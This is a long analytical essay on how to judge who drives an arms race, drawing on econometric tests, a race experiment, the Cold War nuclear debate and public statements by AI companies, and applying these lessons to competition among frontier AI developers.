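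When spending in the security web was 10 per cent higher, a country's own military share was about 1.1 per cent higher. If rivals spent 10 per cent more, the additional effect was only about 0.06 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This effect was about as small when they left out the rest of the security web.

Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may have copied their neighbours' latest equipment, or that a whole region may have responded to the same dangers, such as terrorism or a nearby war. Two enemies in such a region could raise their military budgets at the same time without being in an arms race in the usual sense.

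A response can also come before the action it responds to. Suppose a company learns in March that a competitor will release a powerful model in June, and moves its own release forward to May. Someone looking only at the release dates would think the competitor was reacting. In 1909 Britain ordered battleships in response to German ones that Germany was not building, so German shipbuilding figures could not explain the British order.

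There is also very little data. *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Smith, Sola and Spagnolo, 2000) counts eleven quantities to estimate in a basic version of Richardson's model with random errors and a single outside influence on each country. Military budgets provide one observation a year. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT contain sixteen quarters. An equation explaining one company's effort by the past four quarters of its own effort and that of four competitors would need twenty coefficients, so the data could not determine them.

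Longer data series would help only if the relationship stayed the same. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) concludes that the strength of reaction is unlikely to be constant over time, and that most of the empirical work confirms this. It also concludes that researchers can't study two countries in isolation from the wider strategic situation. Both problems seem likely to be worse in AI. A company with one serious competitor in 2023 may have had several by 2026, and its goals, owners and access to chips may also have changed.

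### Granger causality

Many researchers have tried to get around these problems with an idea that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series is Granger-causal for another if its past helps to predict the other, beyond what the other's own past and any further information in the model already predict. For two military budgets and two years of history, the equation is:

$$x_t = c + p_1x_{t-1} + p_2x_{t-2} + q_1y_{t-1} + q_2y_{t-2} + u_t$$

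Here xₜ is one country's budget this year, the p terms contain its own past budgets, the q terms contain its rival's, c is a constant, and uₜ is what the equation doesn't explain. If q₁ and q₂ are both zero, the rival's past budgets add nothing to the prediction. The test measures how surprising the data would be if both were zero. Researchers then swap the two countries and run the test again.

Granger tests are attractive because nobody has to decide in advance who is reacting to whom. But they only show whether one thing helps predict another, which doesn't establish that it causes it. Dunne and Smith (2010) give the example of weather forecasts, which are Granger-causal for the weather although few people think that they cause it. Similarly, a large AI company might use a published technique in its models in spring, and a smaller company might do the same in autumn. The large company's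 progress would then predict the small company's, even if neither was reacting to the other.

Expectations can reverse the apparent direction of cause. In one standard economic theory, people base their spending on the income they expect, so spending today predicts income tomorrow, although the expected income is the cause. A reaction can also disappear from the data because it works well. If a government always adjusted its effort just enough to stay a constant distance behind a rival, its effort would not help to predict the distance, because the distance would never change.

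The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the equation, so the same data can yield strong evidence of a predictive link or none. Dunne and Smith tested whether American economic output helped to predict American military spending between 1950 and 2009. When they used two years of history and a time trend, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no predictive link, was 0.02. It fell to 0.0002 when they removed the trend, and rose to 0.50 when they kept the trend but used only one year of history.

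A positive test also doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether one side's increase goes with an increase or a decrease by the other. When Dunne and Smith estimated the direction of the relationship separately, higher military spending went with lower output in the data from 1950 onwards, but with higher output once they included the 1930s and the Second World War.

They then tested six rich countries, using military spending, investment, unemployment and output from 1960 to 2006. Only 3 of the 36 tests that involved military spending were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about two.

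### What the tests found for hostile states

Majeski and Jones (1981) applied the causality test to twelve pairs of military budgets commonly proposed as arms races. They wanted to know why Richardson's model so seldom fitted the data. Either the pairs were not racing, or they were racing in a way the model described badly. In most pairs, they found that the two budgets were independent of each other.

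This result is striking because other researchers had picked out these pairs as likely races. But Granger's definition covers only the prediction of later periods. If both governments respond to each other within a single budget year, their yearly figures can move together even when neither government's past figures predict the other's later ones.

Smith, Sola and Spagnolo tested whether Greece and Turkey reacted to each other's military spending. A reaction seemed likely because the two countries have been antagonists for decades, although both belong to NATO. The study used the share of output that each country spent on its armed forces from 1958 to 1997. It treated each country as choosing either a high or a low share every year, and estimated how likely it was to switch. The researchers rejected, for both countries, the hypothesis of tit-for-tat, in which each country does what the other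 did the year before. They could not reject the hypothesis that each country switched independently of the other.

They think bureaucratic and political inertia explains the figures better than an arms race does. That may be right, but both countries tended to stay high or low for long periods, so there were few switches to study. Sorting shares into only high and low also misses any reaction that raises an already high share slightly.

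*The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys the problems of identification, specification, expectations and stability in estimating arms-race models. *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) concludes that attempts to estimate Richardson's model have generally been unsuccessful. It finds some evidence that the two countries' military spending was cointegrated, meaning that the two series kept to a stable long-run relationship although each wandered on its own. But the relationship was not the kind that a Richardson arms race would produce.

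India and Pakistan are the main exception. Researchers have repeatedly found a stable relationship there that looks like action and reaction, though according to Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith it disappeared in one study that accounted for hostility between the two countries. Their own estimates for individual countries are erratic. Of the 35 countries with rivals, 8 spent significantly more when their rivals did, and 5, including Pakistan, spent significantly less. They advise extreme caution about these figures because they had at most sixteen years of data for each country. Even for the American-Soviet arms race, the results are ambiguous and depend on the model.

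All these failures are only weak evidence that states don't react to each other. The tests often miss real reactions, so they would probably find nothing whether or not states react, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Historians can still identify particular reactions, such as Britain's response to French ironclads, from dated decisions and the reasons officials gave at the time. A statistical test for a link between American and Chinese AI spending would deserve the same caution whether or not it found one.

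### Races between companies

Companies should be easier to study than states, because an industry contains more of them and they make more decisions. In 1994 the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson published *Racing to Invest?*, a study of drug discovery that used ten large pharmaceutical companies' internal records of spending on individual research programmes. After allowing for events that affected all the companies, such as a scientific advance opening up a field, they found only a weak relationship between a company's investment and its rivals'. They also found that a company's research tended to go better when its rivals' did, which suggests that the companies were learning from one another.

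Drug companies' internal records suggest that when several of them invested heavily in the same field, much of the movement came from science that was available to everybody. An outsider who saw only the spending might easily have called it a race. Nobody has comparable records for the frontier AI developers, so an outsider could misread their behavior in the same way.

Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk drives, *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, gives more support to the idea of racing. He followed manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 and measured their progress by how densely their drives stored data. Companies that trailed the leader were the most likely to make an advance, even after he considered several other explanations. Economic theory did not guarantee that result. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists earlier models of research races in which laggards may become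 discouraged, as well as models in which they leap ahead.

We would expect Lerner's pattern if companies hurried to catch up. But a company that is behind also has an easier task, because the leader has already shown what works. A lagging AI developer that improves quickly might be trying harder because of the leader, or might just be learning from it. Its progress would look much the same either way, so data on its effort could help to tell which is happening.

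### An experiment on falling behind

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers set the rules and can watch every decision. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people recruited online to play companies developing a technology. They analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, both players saw each other's earlier choices, then chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development.

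Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. It paid 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

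The danger was that a winner, or a player who had tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who won a nine-round game after choosing Unsafe three times, with a maximum of 60 per cent, had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

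These rules strongly tempt players to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each with the 10 per cent maximum, 27 with the 60 per cent maximum and 7 with the 90 per cent maximum. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would take the whole prize, and would face only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even with the 90 per cent maximum.

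Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often with the 60 and 90 per cent maximums. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later because their model predicted a clearer difference at low risk.

The findings about racing come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest finding is that players tended to follow their opponents. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

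The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so being behind raised them. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had just done. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

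Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as the effect of one round's choice on the next, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game. A computer opponent that chose Unsafe at random moments would have allowed a cleaner test, much as cutting g in Richardson's model and watching y would. The researchers also built a simulation in which some players copy their opponent's last move, and it reproduced the broad pattern of the results. But they chose the simulated players' strategies after seeing the data, so the fit adds little independent support.

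A more important limit for the question of who drives a race is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to having one. Unsafe paid more in every round, and some people might have chosen it just as often alone. Online participants who risked only their own winnings may also behave differently from executives with boards, regulators and reputations to consider. The experiment makes it more plausible that one competitor's haste encourages another's when each can see the other's moves, but it provides little evidence of how strong this effect is among AI developers.

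### What formal models can add

Economists have also built formal models of AI races, which assume that rivals affect one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while the more advanced firm's progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, make similar assumptions but let firms slow down, pause and start again. In the class of equilibria they mainly study, only racing is possible when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the same two firms with the same profits could do either.

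These results show how statistical tests could miss a race. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. Because neither firm's speed changes, a Granger test would find no reaction, even if each firm would have slowed down had it expected the other to. The results don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else is reacting to a rival, because the dependence between firms is one of the assumptions.

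## The dispute over who drove the nuclear arms race

For much of the Cold War, Americans argued about whether their country was driving the nuclear arms race. Statistical tests of American and Soviet military budgets gave ambiguous results, so the debate relied mainly on forecasts, spending figures and statements by former officials. Much of the evidence about the AI race takes the same forms.

### The case that the United States set the pace

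Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made the best-known case that each side's nuclear buildup drove the other's. In September 1967 he said that anything either side did, or could realistically do, to build up its nuclear forces would trigger a reaction from the other, regardless of anyone's intentions. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" and said it fuelled the arms race. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote the speech to reject its argument.

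The argument starts from the time it takes to build weapons. Planners have to prepare for the force an adversary might have in five years. They don't know how large it will be, so they assume the worst and build for that. By the time they learn the force's true size, the government has built the new weapons or committed itself to buying them. The adversary sees these weapons and plans for the worst in turn. George Rathjens, an MIT professor and former government official, wrote in 1969 that the reactions were often premature or exaggerated.

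The account so far blames both sides equally, but Herbert York, a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought the United States was the pace-setter. In his book *Race to Oblivion*, he argued that unilateral American decisions had "set the rate and scale for most of the individual steps", and he put much of the blame on "technological exuberance". If he was right, American restraint should have slowed the Soviet Union too. McNamara hoped it would, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*.

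The main example was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies expected it to mass-produce intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Accounts of the forecasts differ. Joseph Alsop, the journalist who claimed to have invented the phrase, remembered an estimate of about 150 ICBMs by 1961, while The Strategy Bridge gives a 1957 forecast of 1,000 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet force was small and primitive.

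By the early 1960s the United States was so far ahead that American officials were "highly confident" they could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Soviet leaders who suspected this had a strong reason to build more missiles. In York's view, the United States had reacted to a Soviet build-up that wasn't happening, and its reaction helped cause the one that followed.

### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

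The missile gap was a single error that lasted about three years. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter asked whether Americans had gone on overestimating Soviet forces afterwards. He collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers he could find in the Secretary of Defense's annual Posture Statements to Congress, starting in 1962. The predictions covered dates up to mid-1972. He compared them with later American estimates of the forces the Soviet Union had on those dates, made after the weapons were in place.

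Wohlstetter had three reasons for using the Posture Statements instead of intelligence reports. The Secretary gave precise figures. He also told Congress that the top of his range was higher than the highest intelligence estimate, so any exaggeration should have shown up in his figures. And he used them to justify particular American weapons, which made them more relevant to whether the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union.

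| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Actual number above the middle of the range | Actual number above the top of the range | Middle of the range as a share of the actual number (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 14 | 12 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 13 | 12 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 11 | 9 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 49 | 42 | |

Even these figures overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the weapons they predicted were already built or under construction. Wohlstetter found that, counting only further growth, the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the middle of the forecast range implied.

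He attributed the error to a belief that the Soviets needed only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. McNamara told an interviewer in April 1965 that the Soviets showed no sign of wanting a force as large as the American one. They had roughly 200 ICBMs at the time, and 570 by mid-1967.

The 51 predictions come from about ten annual statements by the same department, so they are not independent evidence. A single mistaken belief about Soviet aims would have made most of them too low. Still, repeated underestimates, even if they came from one mistake, are enough to refute the claim that Americans regularly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles and bombers.

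Wohlstetter also thought that people had misunderstood the missile gap, which concerned only ICBMs. In the same years that Americans overestimated Soviet ICBMs, they badly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

In his second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter questioned whether the United States had been racing at all. He found that American spending on strategic forces, the weapons meant for attacking the Soviet homeland or defending the American one, had exceeded $19 billion at 1974 prices in each of three peak years between 1956 and 1961. By 1974 it had fallen to $6.77 billion. Soviet strategic spending had risen steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. He thought it was stretching the word "race" to apply it to two countries whose spending was moving in opposite directions.

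The budget figures also weaken the missile gap as an example. American strategic spending was already very high in 1956, the year before Sputnik, so fear of a missile gap can't have caused the original increase. Alsop complained that President Eisenhower had done little about the forecasts because of his budget ceilings.

But the figures are consistent with the United States driving the Soviet build-up. A country that is far behind can keep building to catch up after the leader has slowed down. In Richardson's model, too, each side responds to the size of the other's arsenal, not to its latest change. So we would expect Soviet growth during an American decline if the Soviets were still reacting to the large force the Americans had built by the early 1960s.

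### Whether an underestimate rules out reaction

In February 1962 McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. It had 570, which was within his range but above the midpoint of 500. If he ordered American missiles because he expected about 500 Soviet ones, he was reacting to the Soviet Union even though his estimate was low.

The underestimates could even have resulted from a Soviet reaction to American missiles. If McNamara didn't realise how strongly those missiles were pushing the Soviets to build, he would have predicted too few Soviet missiles year after year. Wohlstetter's count is therefore about as likely whether or not the United States was setting the pace.

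Wohlstetter accepted that the size of an estimated threat does not determine the response. McNamara's chief argument against a full missile defence of American cities was that the Soviet force would be too large for it, so expecting a large threat led to inaction. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because influential early studies assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s. Wohlstetter added that if "reaction" covers doing more, doing less and doing nothing, the claim that each side reacts to the other is true by definition.

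*Foreign Policy* printed several replies alongside Wohlstetter's second article. The most critical was by the arms control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who accused him of attacking a straw man. He had used an unsourced quotation saying that the United States had "invariably" set the rate and scale of most steps in the race. They found a very similar sentence in York's book, but without the word "invariably". York's sentence was also about who set the pace, and didn't mention estimates of Soviet forces.

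They also objected to his choice of weapons. In their view, Americans tended to recognise too late that the Soviets could invent a weapon, assume too quickly that they would mass-produce it, and then underestimate how long production would continue. Counting missiles and bombers in the 1960s revealed only the last of these errors. In the same years, American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and carry several warheads sooner than they did, and overestimated the number of Soviet anti-missile defences.

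The forecast of Soviet defences is important because the United States acted on it. Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled in another of the replies that the government once expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze wrote that the expected defences were one reason the United States fitted its missiles with multiple warheads, known as MIRVs. His memory alone would be weak evidence, but Halperin and Stone quote the 1967 Posture Statement, according to which the United States had to plan on the assumption that Soviet defences would protect the major cities by the early 1970s.

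This evidence for an American reaction is stronger than any evidence against one in Wohlstetter's count, because a reason recorded at the time links a forecast to a decision. It came from the same series of documents that he used. But Nitze thought the episode also counted against a simple spiral, because the American warheads helped persuade the Soviets to abandon defences that would no longer have worked.

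### Who was racing whom

In 1975 the political scientist Graham Allison asked who was racing whom. The question matters because neither the American nor the Soviet government was a single decision-maker. Congressman Les Aspin had said on television in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, and never with the Soviet Union. If he was right, a military service would keep buying weapons to protect its share of the budget whatever Moscow did.

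The same kind of explanation works for the Soviet side. While working with RAND, Allison attributed the early Soviet weakness in nuclear weapons to the dominance of the army's Ground Forces. They controlled the missiles until 1960 and, according to The Strategy Bridge, had no interest in attacking another continent. James Schlesinger, who was also at RAND and later became Secretary of Defense, called the action-reaction model "half-baked". He thought Soviet planners sometimes responded to the United States, but slowly and within limits set by budgets and entrenched organisations.

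A bureaucratic explanation can become too flexible, since rivalry between services could explain either a small missile force or a large one. It is more convincing when it predicts a change at a particular time. The Soviet Union created a separate missile service in 1960, and its ICBM force grew rapidly from the middle of the decade, as we would expect if the new service wanted missiles of its own. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the large American lead could explain the same timing.

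Wohlstetter doubted that bureaucracies alone would produce an arms race. He argued that other parts of government compete for the same money, and that some officials have the job of cutting budgets. Organisations are also better known for resisting change than for frantic innovation. His argument is persuasive against the idea of ever-faster growth, but less so against the more modest claim that each service kept American forces larger than they would otherwise have been.

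### The 2021 study and its witnesses

The action-reaction account outlived the Cold War. Critics of the current programme to modernise American nuclear weapons say it will start a new arms race, and Trachtenberg and colleagues wrote their study to answer them. They conclude that the United States "has not been the first cause driver of an arms race" and that other countries have not matched its restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy, a research centre in Virginia, published the study, and the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation funded it. Trachtenberg and Payne had both held senior posts at the Pentagon.

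The study examines eight turning points in American policy, from the decision in the late 1960s and early 1970s to forgo a national missile defence to the modernisation begun under President Obama. It compares what critics predicted at each one with what happened next. For example, supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences said it would make a Soviet offensive build-up unnecessary, but the largest Soviet increase came after the treaty. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, critics predicted a new arms race. Instead, the withdrawal coincided with a US-Russian agreement on deep cuts in deployed weapons.

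Testing past predictions is a good method, and the study shows that several confident forecasts were wrong. It is less successful at showing what drove the Soviet Union, because all eight turning points are American decisions. To find out whether the Soviets were reacting, a researcher would need to start from Soviet decisions and ask what prompted them. The timing of the Soviet increase after 1972 also cannot show that the treaty had no effect, because the increase might have been larger without it.

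The researchers also interviewed fourteen people, all Americans and nearly all former officials. Some had served under Democratic presidents, but many had worked on the policies whose critics the researchers set out to refute. None accepted the critics' view of current policy. Their agreement is weak evidence against that view, because the researchers chose them rather than sampling experts at random.

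Some of the study's own evidence points to American influence. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, told the researchers that McNamara "helped to fuel the Soviet buildup" by freezing the American force at 1,000 Minuteman ICBM silos, because the Soviets could then design their missiles to destroy a known number of targets. If he was right, restraint does not always bring restraint, but his account also supports the claim that American choices shaped Soviet ones. The study allows for interactions of this kind. It denies only that the United States led a simple cycle of action and reaction, which is a much weaker conclusion than a reader might take from "not the first cause".

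The March 2021 text found "no empirical evidence" that other countries responded to American restraint with restraint of their own. The shorter version that Trachtenberg and colleagues published in June changed this to "virtually no" evidence. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate at least once. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Gorbachev may have had his own reasons to bring those weapons under control.

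### "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build"

Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, said this to the House Budget Committee in 1979, after telling it that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint. Trachtenberg and colleagues report that many of their interviewees quoted the remark. It is the most famous sentence in the dispute, and its value as evidence depends on which rival claims we are comparing.

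The first half doesn't help distinguish between them, because they are all consistent with both sides building. The second half is more useful. Suppose the Soviet Union kept building through ten years of American cuts. We can compare three explanations, using probabilities invented to show the reasoning.

| Explanation of Soviet building | Chance that it continues through American cuts | Likelihood ratio in favour of domestic reasons |
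|---|---|---|
| The Soviets build for domestic reasons | 90% | |
| They are catching up with a larger American force | 60% | 1.5 |
| They match each year's American change | 5% | 18 |

On these figures, Brown's observation nearly rules out mechanical matching as an explanation and hardly affects the catching-up explanation. Catching up fits the late 1960s well but the 1970s less well, because by then the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Still, a Soviet planner who worried about the accuracy of American missiles might have thought his country was behind.

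The kind of spending the Americans cut also matters. The study reports that US defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978. But 1968 was near the height of the Vietnam War, and the end of that war didn't make the Soviet Union any safer from American missiles. Much of the earlier fall in strategic spending came from scrapping old bombers and air defences. The United States was also adding MIRVs while its budget shrank, so Soviet leaders may not have seen the cuts as restraint.

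Brown was also a cabinet member discussing his budget with the committee that examined it. He had good information about Soviet forces, but also a reason to emphasise the Soviet build-up, whatever its cause. When Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked him that April whether the two countries were like apes on a treadmill, each running because the other did, he replied, "Certainly not in that simplistic form." This answer is more guarded than his famous line and leaves room for some reaction between the two countries.

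### What Soviet witnesses changed

Until the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans on both sides of the argument had to infer Soviet motives from missiles and speeches. Afterwards, researchers could interview the people who had planned the Soviet forces. A 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull drew on such interviews. As Trachtenberg and colleagues quote it, the study concluded that the Soviets responded to "qualitative technological advances" by the United States, but that the growth in the number of weapons was driven mainly by the need to keep their own vast defence industry producing.

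This gives some support to York's view on the kinds of weapons the Soviets built and more to the bureaucratic explanation on how many they built, a split that neither side had expected. It also suggests that Wohlstetter's forecasters did so badly because they asked how many missiles Soviet strategy required instead of how many Soviet industry would go on making.

General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet war planner, gave the same researchers an account in which the Soviets were reacting less to the Americans. The Strategy Bridge quotes him as saying that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority" and calling this a natural result of world politics. His testimony counts against McNamara's hope that the Soviets would be content with stability. But it doesn't show what they would have done if the Americans had built less, because a government can want superiority over a rival and still adjust its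 effort to the rival's strength.

These witnesses were recalling decisions from up to thirty years earlier, after their state had lost the competition and disappeared. Generals and industrialists also had reason to blame each other for waste. Even so, Soviet planners are better witnesses to Soviet motives than the American officials the debate had relied on.

### The naval scare of 1909

Trachtenberg and colleagues find the same pattern in the naval race between Britain and Germany. In 1905 Britain built four large warships to Germany's two. Britain reduced its programme in 1906 and again in 1907, and Germany increased its own both times. Trachtenberg and colleagues take this as an early case of restraint that the other side did not return, and quote a historian's verdict that the Germans started the race in 1898.

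Britain had cut the number of ships, but in 1906 it also launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a faster battleship with more big guns than any before it. The *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a less unequal start. Britain was holding back in the number of ships in 1906, even though it had just made the largest move of the race in quality. German building in those two years could have been a response to the new ship, a continuation of Germany's 1898 plan, or both.

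Like the missile gap, the 1909 scare that led Britain to order four extra battleships was a false alarm. Germany was expanding its fleet, but by less than the British feared. Someone could use the episode to argue either that Germany was driving the race or that British alarm was.

### Errors that recur in attribution

**Choosing the measure.** Wohlstetter compared several measures of American strategic strength, and they don't all point the same way.

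| Measure | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Offensive warheads | About half as many again in 1972 as in 1958–60 |
| Offensive and defensive warheads together | About 30% higher at the 1964 peak than in 1972 |
| Total explosive energy | Two and a half times as high at its peak as in 1972 |
| Area the weapons could damage | Nearly twice as large at the 1960 peak as in 1972 |
| Strategic budget, after inflation | Nearly three times as high in 1961 as in 1974 |

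A large bomb destroys less area per megaton than a small one because it wastes much of its energy on ground it has already destroyed. Analysts therefore raise each weapon's yield, in megatons, to the power of two-thirds, so one 8-megaton bomb counts the same as four 1-megaton bombs. Wohlstetter had good reasons to distrust a simple count of warheads, but someone who wanted to show that the United States was racing could have chosen that count and left out the other four measures. Similarly, in AI, China looks far behind if we measure compute but much closer to the front if we measure the use of freely downloadable models.

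**Choosing the start date.** The nuclear competition has no obvious first move. The United States appears to be responding if we start with the Soviet missiles of the mid-1960s, but the Soviet Union does if we start with the American lead a few years earlier. We could also start with the American bombers of the 1950s, since the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces until the early 1960s. Wohlstetter thought the American move from bombs to missiles was basically a response to those defences. Wohlstetter's predictions begin just after the missile gap, and the 2021 study begins after the American build-up of the early 1960s. Similarly, the United States appears to be responding if an account of the AI race begins with DeepSeek's release in January 2025, while China does if it begins with the chip restrictions of October 2022.

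Participants' statements about the arms race can mislead. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the world to think he had more ICBMs than he did, and many Americans believed him. McNamara described the race as a cycle of action and reaction while arguing against a large missile defence, and Brown denied that the Soviets responded to restraint while discussing a defence budget. Both men may have been sincere, but a politician's explanation of an arms race usually supports a policy, and he may have chosen the policy before the explanation.

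The order in which weapons were deployed does not reliably show who was reacting to whom. The United States developed MIRVs partly to defeat Soviet defences that were never built, so a chronology of deployments would include the American response but not the defences it was meant to defeat. A later deployment is also not necessarily a response to an earlier one. Weapons take years to develop, so a missile that appears a year after a rival's may result from a decision made long before. Similarly, a data centre that opens a few months after a competitor announces one may not be a response, because its owner must have secured the land, power and chips well in advance.

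## What public and private statements show

McNamara and Brown each described the nuclear arms race in a way that suited the policy he was defending. Executives and politicians who talk about the AI race usually want something too, such as a contract, a law or an investment. Their statements can still be useful evidence, mainly of what they believe. Working out who drives the race from those beliefs takes several more steps.

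### From "we are racing" to "they are driving the race"

Suppose a company says that it is racing. Anyone who concludes that the company drives the race is assuming four things:

1. The company means what it says.
2. Its belief makes it go faster than it otherwise would.
3. Its rivals notice or expect the extra speed, and go faster in response.
4. Nobody else would have made them go that fast anyway.

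If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 per cent. The company's own statements can support the first assumption and sometimes the second, but they can provide little support for the last two, which are about its rivals.

Even a sincere statement about racing tends to name a rival as the cause. If OpenAI speeds up because it fears Google, then Google is driving OpenAI. OpenAI may also be driving Google, but the people who would know are at Google. So a company's honest admission that it is racing is better evidence that the rival it names is driving the race than that the company itself is.

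The speaker may also be the wrong person to ask. A company's lobbyist probably doesn't decide when its next model begins training, and may not know why others chose that date.

### How much different statements are worth

We can compare two kinds of company. A sincere company goes faster because of its rival. An opportunist would go just as fast without the rival, but finds the race a useful argument. We start with even odds between the two and consider two pieces of evidence. All the probabilities are invented.

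| Evidence | Chance if the company is sincere | Chance if it is an opportunist | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it is sincere after finding the evidence | Confidence after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public filing that warns about the rival | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% | 33% |
| An internal order to ship before the rival | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% | 42% |

The filing barely changes the odds, because an opportunist would almost certainly write it too. It would take 23 independent filings like this one to provide as much evidence as the one internal order, and repeated filings by the same company are not independent. On these figures, a company that had every reason to mention its rival in public would lose more credibility by staying silent than it would gain by speaking up.

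The same question works for any statement: how likely is it that someone who didn't mean it would make it anyway? Ranked from weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

- Lobbying and speeches. They cost little, and the speaker chooses words to suit the audience.
- Remarks to investors. American securities law punishes some false statements, especially in the documents for a share sale. But a company raising money gains from describing a huge prize and a close contest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing.
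- Statements against the speaker's interest. These can be strong evidence, but only if the speaker knows that they are costly.
- Testimony under oath. A witness risks prosecution for lying and faces questions from a hostile lawyer. But the witness is often describing events from years earlier, after preparing with lawyers of their own.
- Internal messages from the time of a decision. The writer has no public to persuade, and colleagues would often notice a false reason.

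This ranking of evidence is only a rough guide. Executives exaggerate to motivate their staff, and an internal message can also be a request for money. A sworn answer that hurts the witness may be better evidence than a vague email.

### OpenAI's filing to the White House

In February 2025 the US government asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's 15-page reply on 13 March. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek's progress showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the reply. Lehane linked every group of requests to China, but OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason for each.

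| What OpenAI asked for | How Lehane connected it to China | Business reason to want it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones | Lower costs and less legal risk |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says | Cheaper data and fewer lawsuits |
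| Government support for data centres and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by China | Cheaper computing power |
| Export rules that are strict on China and looser for friendly countries | China should not have access to American AI systems | Larger markets and weaker competitors |
| Faster government purchasing | China has ambitious plans for AI in its own government | The government is a customer |

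OpenAI would probably have wanted most of this even if China had no AI industry. Lehane may still be sincere, since a company that truly feared China might ask for the same things. A request that went against OpenAI's interests would be better evidence of his motives. He comes closest when he suggests security requirements for data centres in friendly countries, which could raise OpenAI's costs, but some of those requirements would also shut out Chinese equipment and models.

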